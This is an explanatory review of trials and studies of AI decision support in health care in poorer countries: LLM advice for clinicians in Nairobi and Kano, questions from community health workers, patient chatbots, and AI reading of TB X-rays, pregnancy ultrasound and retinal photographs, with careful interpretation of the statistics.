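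These gains required a lot of work by Penda's managers. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Among clinicians without the tool, whose notes the software checked without showing them the alerts, the share stayed at about 40%.

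The study was not independent of OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. OpenAI funded it, chose the physicians who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. The physicians often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit included a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement like this usually makes real differences harder to detect rather than creating false ones.

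Patients did not report a clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI support said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached only 39% of patients for the follow-up.

Patients' behaviour may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek further care outside Penda (8%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12%). Korom and colleagues suggest that the patients given inappropriate medicines felt their need for medicine had been met.

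### Harmful advice

An LLM can also introduce errors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button for advice. Clinicians pressed it in 47% of all visits.

Physicians judged that 99% of the LLM's responses agreed with local guidelines, but that 115 (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problems were recommending an unsuitable medicine and failing to consider a serious alternative diagnosis.

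About 3% of responses contained false or invented information. In one, the LLM took "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. Another treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

Clinicians kept 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations in their final notes, 25 in full and 42 in part. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. The LLM also made 118 notes safer by reducing a risk in the clinician's first draft.

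The notes that became safer outnumbered those that ended up with harmful advice. But this count gives a slightly wrong dose the same weight as a missed emergency, so it cannot show that the LLM did more good than harm. Physicians had safety concerns about 37% of the original notes, and the LLM reduced the risk in only about a fifth of those.

### The randomised trial in Nairobi

In a trial published in June 2026, Agweyu and colleagues tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The trial used the background version of the tool, ran in all 16 clinics from April to July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The researchers randomly assigned AI Consult to 52 clinical officers, while 51 others used the same electronic record without it.

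The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days of the visit, which included:

- returning to a clinic because symptoms had not cleared up
- an unplanned move to emergency care or a higher-level facility
- a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

Interviewers phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two Kenyan family physicians then independently judged each reported event. Neither the interviewers nor the physicians knew which patients' clinicians had access to AI.

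Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI support and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours AI, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a difference.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point opposite ways

The raw percentages slightly favour care without AI, but the adjusted odds ratio favours AI. This can happen because the lottery assigned clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups' patients were split differently between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

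If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

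AI reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures in total because most of its patients went to clinic A.

The trial's main analysis corrects for this by adjusting for which clinic each patient visited. It also adjusts for differences between clinicians. The adjusted result is therefore a better estimate of the tool's effect than the raw percentages, which are not good evidence that AI harmed patients.

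The adjusted estimate is still uncertain. It favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because each clinic had only about 12 failures and the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

### What the trial rules out

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The confidence interval rules out an effect that large, but not a reduction of a quarter or a third.

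If 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure without AI, the interval would range from about 9 fewer failures to 2 more. The researchers' own calculation, which uses a different statistical model, gives a best estimate of 5 fewer failures, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Preventing 5 failures per 1,000 patients would be worthwhile for a tool whose LLM costs 4 cents per patient, but the trial was too small to establish whether the tool achieves this.

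Hospital admission and death matter more than a return visit, but they are even rarer. They affected 14 patients with AI and 17 without. Suppose AI cut such events from 4 per 1,000 patients to 3:

- With 4,650 patients in each group, about as many as in the trial, researchers would expect 19 events without AI and 14 with it. The difference of 5 is no bigger than the typical variation due to chance, which is about 6 (the square root of the total number of events).
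- With 50,000 in each group, they would expect 200 and 150. The difference of 50 is much bigger than the typical variation of about 19.

The researchers therefore estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on such events. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told NPR it would take about 139,000. The organisers decided not to extend the trial. A large rollout such as Horizon1000 could include enough patients if clinics received AI in an order set by lottery.

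For the same reason, the trial is weak evidence that the tool is safe. Reviewers attributed no deaths or hospital admissions to AI, but a rare harm could easily have gone undetected among fewer than 5,000 patients.

### What improved and what did not

The six Kenyan family physicians on the trial's expert panel also assessed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with AI.

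Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient after adjustment, from an average of $3.85. That was more than the LLM's cost of 4 cents, which excludes software, support and training. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is less reliable than the main results. Clinicians with AI may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, since they did not prescribe antibiotics detectably less often to patients with a fever (76%, compared with 79% without AI).

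Other specific measures of care did not improve:

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Those newly diagnosed who started treatment | 17% | 24% |
| At-risk patients tested for diabetes | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Assessed young children diagnosed with malnutrition | 38% | 36% |

All these differences could be due to chance. Some of the groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements in them. But the measures show no general pattern of better care, even though the notes received better ratings.

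The median consultation lasted 11 minutes both with and without AI, and patients in the two groups were equally satisfied. In the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, the median consultation lasted 16 minutes with AI and 13 without.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Mateen calling the findings "reassuring but also sobering". His colleague Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up without treatment. For an illness such as a cold, a better clinical decision may change what the patient pays but not how soon they recover.

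### Two opinions on the same patient in Kano

Most studies of AI advice assess care from the clinician's notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) also had a physician examine each patient. Their study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, covered 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano between January and May 2025.

Each patient first saw one of 21 community health extension workers, who have three years of licensed training. The health worker wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and medicines, then revised it after an LLM commented on it. A physician then examined the patient separately and provided the treatment, so neither of the health worker's plans affected the patient.

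Research staff offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection. Once the results were available, the physician rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. In the early weeks, a software fault always showed physicians the original plan first, so the ratings come only from the later visits.

The health workers liked the LLM. They changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits and their diagnoses in 41%, and said in 95% of visits that it helped them provide better care. Other measures give a less favourable picture:

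| Measure | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, according to on-site physicians | 64% | 63% |
| Wrong treatment for malaria, anaemia or urinary infection, judged by test results | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Any error, according to academic reviewers (59 selected patients) | 63% | 48% |
| Any error, according to on-site physicians (same 59 patients) | 93% | 90% |

Only the academic reviewers' ratings improved by more than chance could easily explain. These reviewers, three doctors with postgraduate training, worked from the written notes of 59 patients whose original plan the on-site physician had considered especially harmful, or whose two plans the physician had rated very differently. Their results therefore do not represent all patients, but the two sets of ratings for these 59 are a fair comparison.

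On-site physicians saw small changes. The share of treatment plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, while the number of tests of little use rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

The laboratory results were also mixed. The LLM's advice led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. One health worker also dropped a test that would have been positive, but kept the drug, after misreading the LLM's advice to confirm malaria before treating it.

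For the other two conditions, the LLM led health workers to order more tests, but nearly all were negative:

| Condition | Tests added | Positive results | Share positive | Share positive in the wider testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 27 | 1 | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 1 | 6.7% | 4.2% |

These percentages are very uncertain because there was only one positive result for each condition. For anaemia, there is no sign that the LLM picked out the right patients. The extra tests might still be worth their cost of about 50 cents each, since a missed illness can be expensive.

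The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, so an LLM might help more or less at other times of year. The physicians were also an imperfect standard, because they failed to order a test for nearly all the patients with anaemia, who made up 10.9% of those in the wider testing.

### Why notes can be misleading

A reviewer who has only the notes cannot see what the clinician missed. Suppose a health worker diagnoses malaria in a feverish woman without asking whether she has pain when urinating. The notes describe a fever and a plan to test for malaria, which looks reasonable. A physician who asks about the pain will see that she likely has a urinary infection, which the plan does not address. The LLM also has only the notes, so it can make the plan more consistent with them and still miss the infection.

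AI can also change what clinicians write in their notes without changing the care they give. By the end of Korom and colleagues' study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote about 600 characters per note, compared with 490 for those without it. A clinician who had always told patients when to come back might start writing it down. Reviewers would then count one fewer error, although the patient had received the same care.

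The problem may be worse when another LLM does the grading. Treatment errors at Penda fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings and by 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may score well with one LLM because they wrote their notes to satisfy another.

The reviewers in Kano may sometimes have been right when the on-site physicians were wrong. Abaluck and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed most about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM encouraged health workers to do more about it, and the reviewers gave the revised plans credit for this. The reviewers had more training and may have been more aware of the risk of a stroke years later, while the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that these patients would keep taking their tablets.

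Better notes can be useful in themselves, for example to the next clinician who sees the patient, but they are weaker evidence of better care than an examination of the patient or a laboratory test.

### Why health workers did not filter out bad advice

Developers often rely on clinicians to reject an LLM's mistakes, but this worked poorly in Kano. The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these changes would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear.

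Health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that moved their plan towards the physician's and 34% of those that moved it away. They were better at judging some kinds of suggestion than others:

| Type of suggestion | Followed when it moved towards the physician's plan | Followed when it moved away |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |

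Each rate is the study's average number of suggestions followed, divided by the average number made. An LLM, GPT-5, sorted the suggestions, so some may be in the wrong group.

The filtering was probably weak because recognising a bad suggestion takes much the same knowledge as making a good plan. A health worker who does not know when to test for anaemia will struggle to judge an LLM's advice to do so. Health workers had little reason to report mistakes, because the study required them to explain each one in writing. They reported mistakes in 0.5% of visits, but when the study ended, more than half of them said that the LLM had made errors.

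Health workers' incomplete notes were part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved. But the LLM still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

Training doctors to use AI does not seem to stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 Pakistani doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those with unaltered advice.

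Errors in the AI's advice lowered the average score by 14 points after adjustment. Since only three of the six cases had errors, the average loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. Having experts check the AI's advice in advance may therefore protect patients better than warning clinicians to be careful.

Clinicians also reject good advice. In the Nairobi trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

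Some of these officers may have misjudged the advice. Others may have agreed with it but not acted on it, which would be another case of the know-do gap. A stricter alert might lead more of them to follow the advice, but it would also make them more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

### Would newer models or other clinics give better results?

Supporters of AI can argue that the Nairobi trial tested an old model, GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Newer models do better on written cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared several newer models with physicians on 150 primary care cases. For the initial treatment, Claude Opus scored 86.6 out of 100 and physicians scored 61.2. Gemini scored only 62.9, so not every newer model has a large advantage over physicians.

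A better model would help most where the advice was poor. In Kano, about a third of suggestions moved plans away from the physician's, and a model that made fewer such suggestions would need less filtering. A better model might also detect more problems. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where AI Consult's final rating of the treatment was green.

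But if 92% of the advice in red alerts was already appropriate, a better model could bring only a small further gain unless clinicians also followed more of the good advice they received.

Another reply is that Penda's clinics were already good, so there was little for AI to improve. Penda audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. An older, rule-based system and other reforms had raised adherence to guidelines from about 40% to over 90%, according to Korom and colleagues. Many clinicians in the comparison group had probably also used the 2024 version of AI Consult. If they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate the tool's full effect.

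AI might therefore help more in weaker clinics, where clinicians make more mistakes. But Penda also had the reliable computers, laboratories, pharmacies and managers who coached staff that the tool needs. Clinicians in a rural public clinic may make more errors but be less able to correct them. The Kano study gives some reason for caution, because the LLM's advice made little difference even though 64% of the original plans had errors. Its clinics were also private and well staffed, so neither study provides direct evidence about rural public clinics.

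The trial followed patients for only 14 days, so it could also have missed later benefits, such as those from a more complete record at the patient's next visit. It is less likely to have missed benefits from treating high blood pressure or diabetes. Treating these conditions mainly prevents illness years later, which a 14-day study cannot detect, but the trial found no sign that clinicians with AI diagnosed and treated more of these patients.

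Together, these replies are good reasons to run larger and longer trials with newer models, especially in public clinics, but they do not make it likely that the tool Penda tested had a large effect on patients' short-term health.

### Could clinicians lose their skills?

Clinicians who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. This would matter most in clinics where the power or internet connection often fails.

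Early evidence from Nairobi suggests the opposite. Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits in which the tool's first check of any part was red, before the clinician had seen its advice on that part. This share fell from 45% to 35% in 11 weeks among clinicians with AI, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. The clinicians with AI seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes, or at least to write notes that did not trigger an alert.

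However, 11 weeks is too short to rule out a slow loss of skill, and these clinicians always had the tool running. A better test would be to switch it off after a year or more and compare their decisions with those of clinicians who had never used it.

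## AI for community health workers, patients and screening

The clinics in the Nairobi and Kano studies had trained staff. But many poor people first see a community health worker (a local person with limited clinical training) or see nobody. These patients may have the most to gain from AI, because even imperfect advice could be better than what they get now.

LLMs answer community health workers' written questions well, but researchers have hardly tested whether patients benefit. An LLM helps members of the public much less than its test scores suggest. The evidence is stronger for software that reads medical images, especially chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB).

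### Questions from community health workers in Rwanda

Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers treat a few common illnesses and refer other patients to health centres. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 of these workers to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda. Nurses rejected about a fifth of the recordings as inaudible or incomplete, which left 5,609 questions. Malaria was the most common named topic, followed by the care of mothers and newborns.

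Five LLMs answered the questions, and so did Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses. Six senior doctors then used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the answers to 506 of the questions on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, possible harm and fit with local conditions.

| Who answered | Average rating in English |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
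| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |
| General practitioners | About 3.7 |

The general practitioners' rating is calculated by subtracting Gemini's average lead over them, 0.83 points, from Gemini's rating. The LLMs' ratings were on average 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda, but still higher than the clinicians'. This excludes Meditron, a model with special medical training, whose Kinyarwanda answers were unusable.

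The LLMs' answers were over 500 times cheaper than the clinicians'. An LLM's answer cost about 0.35 cents in English and 0.44 cents in Kinyarwanda, while the researchers paid nurses $3.80 per answer and general practitioners $5.43. They think these rates are higher than a real advice service would pay.

Having clinicians check the LLM's answers would cost much more than generating them. If every community health worker in Rwanda asked one question each working day, the answers in Kinyarwanda would cost about $66,000 a year. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that having clinicians review them all would cost over $13 million, even at a tenth of the rate they paid their own reviewers. A national service would therefore have to check a small sample or find a reliable way to automate the checks.

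### What the ratings leave out

The doctors may have scored longer answers higher, as in the Kenyan study of written cases. The LLMs gave long, structured answers, while the clinicians were brief. General practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important. A health worker treating a sick child may prefer a short answer.

The questions were also unusually complete. Each worker attended a one-day workshop on how to describe a case. In ordinary use, a worker might leave out a danger sign because they did not know it mattered. An LLM could uncover some of these omissions by asking follow-up questions, but the study tested only single answers. The workers recorded their questions somewhere quiet, and linguists corrected the transcripts before the LLMs received them, so the small drop in Kinyarwanda does not include the effect of speech recognition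 errors.

The doctors also did not rate what the workers would have done without help. Outperforming a general practitioner is impressive, but most villages do not have one on call, so it is more useful to compare a worker with an LLM to the same worker without it.

In *Evaluating frontline health workers' responses to patient inquiries*, Moosa, Malumi and colleagues had 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Nigeria answer health questions with and without ChatGPT. Clinicians and patients rated the answers written with ChatGPT as more accurate, complete and empathetic. But these were written answers, so the study could not show whether anyone received better care.

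### Studies of real consultations

In a second Rwandan study, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned to record 800 consultations between community health workers and real patients in two districts. An LLM reads a translated transcript of each consultation, without the worker's decision, and decides whether to refer the patient to a health centre. Panels of three doctors then judge both the LLM's and the worker's referral decisions.

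The panels make each judgment twice, first from the transcript alone and then knowing how the patient fared over the next 5 to 14 days. The second time, they can find mistakes that looked reasonable at first. For example, a child who everyone thought had a cold might turn out to have pneumonia.

Recruitment began in July 2025. The study excludes emergencies, where a wrong referral decision does the most harm. The workers never see the LLM's advice, so the study cannot show whether they would follow it or whether their patients would benefit.

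According to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*, a trial in Nigeria does let health workers consult an LLM, by voice over a phone line. The trial involves 100 community health extension workers and is due to cover about 3,000 patient encounters. Like the workers in Kano, these extension workers have more training than most community health workers.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

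Some pilots compare the software's decisions with those of the workers who use it. In four Ugandan districts, an AI-assisted fever-tracking system showed high agreement with village health teams, the country's community health workers, according to *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026).

High agreement suggests that the system would not disrupt the teams' work, but it is weak evidence that the system's decisions are correct. Suppose that 10 of 100 feverish children are seriously ill. If a worker and the system refer the same five of them and nobody else, they agree about all 100 children but miss half of those who are seriously ill.

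Agreement can also be high by chance when most patients are not seriously ill. If a worker and the software each referred 10% of children at random, they would still agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Workers may also agree with software because they defer to it. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes earlier research with ASHAs, India's community health workers, who often assumed AI was infallible. Many also misread simple charts meant to explain its predictions. If workers see the software's answer before they decide, their agreement may reflect trust more than the software's accuracy.

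A better test is to find out what was wrong with each patient, including those the worker would have sent home. In *Community health workers identify children requiring health center admission in Northern Uganda*, which did not involve an LLM, community health workers assessed 636 children and referred all of them to a health centre, so the researchers could see which ones needed admission. This approach costs more than measuring agreement, and many families make an unnecessary trip. Gabriel and colleagues avoided both problems in their Nigerian benchmark by using fictional cases, but these had no real outcomes to check.

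A fall in referrals is equally hard to interpret. After Rwanda introduced a smartphone tool that guided community health workers through symptoms and treatment, referrals to health facilities fell by about 24%. The drop saved time and money for patients the workers could treat safely, but harmed any who needed a clinic and stayed at home.

Software can be useful to health workers even if it does not improve their decisions. *AI-powered tools transform TB detection in Uganda* (Nabatanzi, 2026) reports that Ugandan workers who screened people for TB used to carry bulky paper records that rain could destroy. A digital tool can avoid both problems, provided workers are able to charge it.

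Most evidence on health outcomes comes from studies of older kinds of software. In Lesotho, a cluster-randomised trial compared diabetes care in clinics with care from trained community health workers, who could prescribe first-line drugs with the help of decision-support software. *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho* reports that the health workers' patients were more likely than clinic patients to start and stay in care. Their blood sugar also tended to be lower, but the trial was too small to confirm this. The workers also had training, drugs and a defined set of patients, so the result supports the whole programme and not the software alone.

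### Message services and chatbots for patients

PROMPTS, a service from Jacaranda Health, sends text messages to pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya and answers their questions. Software sorts the questions so that staff can deal with urgent ones first. The service works on basic phones.

In a randomised trial in 40 Kenyan health facilities, Vatsa and colleagues (2025) found that PROMPTS produced small improvements, of roughly 0.1 SD or less, in outcomes such as women's knowledge and preparation for birth. The trial tested reminders and answers from human staff as well as software, so it provides little evidence about LLMs. But it suggests that a simple message service can reach many women and change some of what they know and do.

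Two large randomised trials of LLM chatbots took place in China. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 2,113 people in 11 provinces consult P&P Care, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini. A randomly chosen half first watched short videos on how to use it, including how to start and end a conversation.

The main outcome was how well people understood their own health needs, which raters judged from the conversations. Those who had watched the videos scored 2.95 out of 5, and the others 2.34. Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial shows that the videos helped people use it but does not show whether the chatbot was better than ordinary care. The researchers wanted a comparison group that received ordinary care but could not arrange one, partly because doctors were scarce and did not want to be recorded.

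People over 40 gained about twice as much from the videos as younger people. Rural people also gained, but less than urban people (0.53 points compared with 0.73), which fits the sceptics' prediction that those already ahead gain more.

Weak networks also disrupted an earlier pilot of P&P Care, in which only 4 of 10 people in mountainous areas finished a consultation. The team then changed the software to use less data and to keep working through interruptions. In the trial, fewer than 2% of participants dropped out because of network failures.

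The other Chinese trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot that questions patients before they see a specialist and gives the specialist a summary. Consultations averaged about 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot and 4.4 minutes for those who had not. Doctors also rated care coordination much more highly when patients had used it. Shorter consultations would let each specialist see more patients, but they benefit the individual patient only if the specialist still has time to notice what the chatbot missed.

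Neither trial measured whether people got better, and smaller studies have the same gap. PracticePal, a chatbot in rural India, helps people practise a brief treatment for depression that health workers deliver. *A Conversational Agent (PracticePal)* reports that users liked it, but the pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the treatment's. The researchers also gave participants smartphones and data, which a public programme might not be able to afford.

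Patients may also stop using a chatbot early, as many students and teachers do. *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries* (Klapow, Zinser and colleagues, 2026) treats early dropout as one of the main problems for these programmes.

### Why people did worse than the LLM they consulted

The best experiment on members of the public using an LLM took place in the United Kingdom. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults written scenarios in which they had symptoms at home. One described a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

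The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs or to a control group, whose members could use any method they normally would, such as searching the web. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the LLMs.

| | LLM alone named a relevant condition | LLM mentioned one when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
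| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants with an LLM named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The LLMs made no detectable difference to how often participants chose the right course of action. All groups chose correctly about 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

In Bean and colleagues' study, relevant conditions were lost at two points. Given the full facts of 100 typical cases, an LLM would name a relevant condition in about 95. In conversation with participants, it would mention a relevant condition in about 69 cases, and no more than about 34 participants would include one in their final answer.

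The first loss occurred mainly because people did not tell the LLM enough. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant added symptoms later. A doctor would usually ask about the missing symptoms, but the LLMs often answered without asking.

The second loss occurred because people could not tell which suggestions were right. The LLMs mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. About 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the LLM's suggestions at random. Health workers in Kano had similar trouble filtering advice.

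The LLMs also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

These problems did not show up in the usual tests. The LLMs' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did with them. Simulated patients, which were themselves LLMs, got better and less varied results than the human participants. This is a reason for caution about P&P Care's perfect safety record in 1,200 simulated consultations.

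The difficulty is probably somewhat smaller in practice than in the experiment. People who are actually ill know their own symptoms better than someone who has just read about them, and they have more reason to persist. The experiment also used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may ask better questions.

The problem may be worse in poor countries, where many people cannot read and write in the LLM's strongest language as the British participants could. But the British participants also had web search and a national health service, so an LLM that did not help them might still help someone who has neither. The experiment therefore does not rule out the strong version of the optimistic case, but it shows that an LLM's accuracy is poor evidence for it.

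### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Image-reading software avoids the problem of incomplete questions because patients don't have to describe anything. To detect TB, developers train the software on many chest X-rays that experts have labelled. The software then gives each new X-ray a score for how likely TB is, often with a coloured map of the suspicious areas. A health programme chooses a cut-off score, and everyone above it has a laboratory test of their sputum (coughed-up mucus).

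The cut-off determines how many people need this test. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 have TB. With a cut-off that catches 90% of people with TB and correctly clears 70% of the others:

- 9 of the 10 people with TB score above it, and 1 is missed.
- 297 of the 990 people without TB also score above it.

The programme would test 306 people instead of 1,000, and about 1 in 34 of those tested would have TB. The software can therefore greatly reduce the number of laboratory tests, but its result is not a diagnosis. A lower cut-off would find more TB but require more tests.

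Qin and colleagues (2021) compared how well five AI programs and radiologists detected tuberculosis (TB) on X-rays of nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five programs were more accurate than the radiologists. The best could halve the number of laboratory tests while detecting over 90% of people with TB.

The strongest evidence of an effect on care comes from Malawi, a low-income country. MacPherson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,462 adults who had come to a clinic with a cough to one of three groups:

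| | Ordinary care | HIV testing | HIV testing and X-ray read by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started TB treatment within 56 days | 1.1% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Median time to treatment | 11 days | 6 days | 1 day |

People in the X-ray group started treatment at nearly three times the rate of those in ordinary care. The confidence interval is wide, from almost no difference to nearly eight times the rate, because only 28 people in the trial started treatment. The trial cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the X-ray machine. Most clinics like this one have neither a machine nor a radiologist, so the choice is often between X-rays read by software and no X-rays.

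Since 2021 WHO has advised that programmes may use AI software in place of a human reader to interpret chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for TB. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Old TB scars and HIV can both change how an X-ray looks, so accuracy varies with the population and programmes need to choose their cut-off locally. *A Pilot Study Protocol for AI-Assisted Interpretation of Chest X-rays* notes that most progress in AI reading of chest X-rays has come from high-income settings. The Ugandan research team plans to build one of the first labelled sets of images entirely from sub-Saharan Africa.

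Countries are already buying the equipment. In October 2026 the United States handed over ten portable X-ray machines with AI to private health facilities in Uganda, as part of a programme worth about 4.35 billion Ugandan shillings (Ruhweza, 2026, *US brings sh4.35b AI-powered portable X-ray technology to Uganda*). The machines' effect on health will depend partly on what the facilities can do for patients with a high score, who need a sputum test, then usually months of drugs and someone to check that they keep taking them.

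### Ultrasound and the stage of pregnancy

Midwives need to know how far along a pregnancy is to recognise a premature or overdue baby. The usual method is an ultrasound scan by a trained sonographer, who finds and measures parts of the fetus. AI removes the need for most of this skill. A health worker moves the probe across the woman's abdomen in a fixed pattern, known as a blind sweep, and software estimates the stage of pregnancy from the images, so the health worker doesn't have to interpret them.

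Stringer and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately novices could date pregnancies with an AI tool, in 400 women in Zambia and the United States whose dates were already known from an early scan. Between 14 and 27 weeks, the novices' estimates were wrong by an average of 3.2 days, compared with 3.0 days for sonographers using standard equipment. This is strong evidence that the tool is accurate, but the study did not examine whether mothers or babies did better.

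WHO recommends one ultrasound scan before 24 weeks for every pregnant woman, but as of 2025 it had not made a separate recommendation on using AI to estimate gestational age.

Accurate pregnancy dating matters most when the treatment that depends on it can do harm. Steroid injections given to the mother before a premature birth help the baby's lungs to mature. A trial in six low- and middle-income countries, published in 2015, encouraged health workers to give steroids more widely, and newborn deaths rose slightly overall. Many of the women had not been about to give birth early. A later trial, in hospitals that could date pregnancies more reliably and care for premature babies, found that steroids reduced deaths. An AI scan could date pregnancies in a village clinic, but it could not provide the care that premature babies need.

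### Retinal photographs and diabetes

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and cause blindness, often without early symptoms. A nurse can photograph the retina with a special camera, and software then checks the image for signs of damage, such as small bleeds, to determine whether the patient should see an eye specialist.

The most useful trial for poor countries measured whether patients went to an eye clinic after photographs of their eyes showed that they needed a specialist. Mathenge and colleagues (2022) studied 275 such patients in Rwanda. Of those who received the AI's result immediately, 51.5% went to the clinic, compared with 39.6% of those who waited several days for a human grader's report. The speed of the result probably mattered more than whether it came from an AI or a human. Almost half of the patients with an immediate result still did not go, and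 the trial did not measure whether patients kept their sight.

Poor retinal photographs are another obstacle. Beede and colleagues (2020) observed a Google system in 11 Thai clinics. It rejected 21% of the images as too unclear to read. Some rooms were too bright for good photographs. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy. As of 2025, WHO had no specific recommendation on using AI to read retinal photographs.

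### Why evidence on scans is ahead of evidence on chatbots

Image-reading software is easier to test than a health chatbot because each program answers one fixed question. Researchers can check a program's TB result against a sputum test, or its estimate of a pregnancy's date against an early scan. A chatbot may receive any question in any wording, and often no test can show whether its advice was good. Researchers have therefore relied on ratings, but Abaluck and colleagues found in Kano that these can be misleading.

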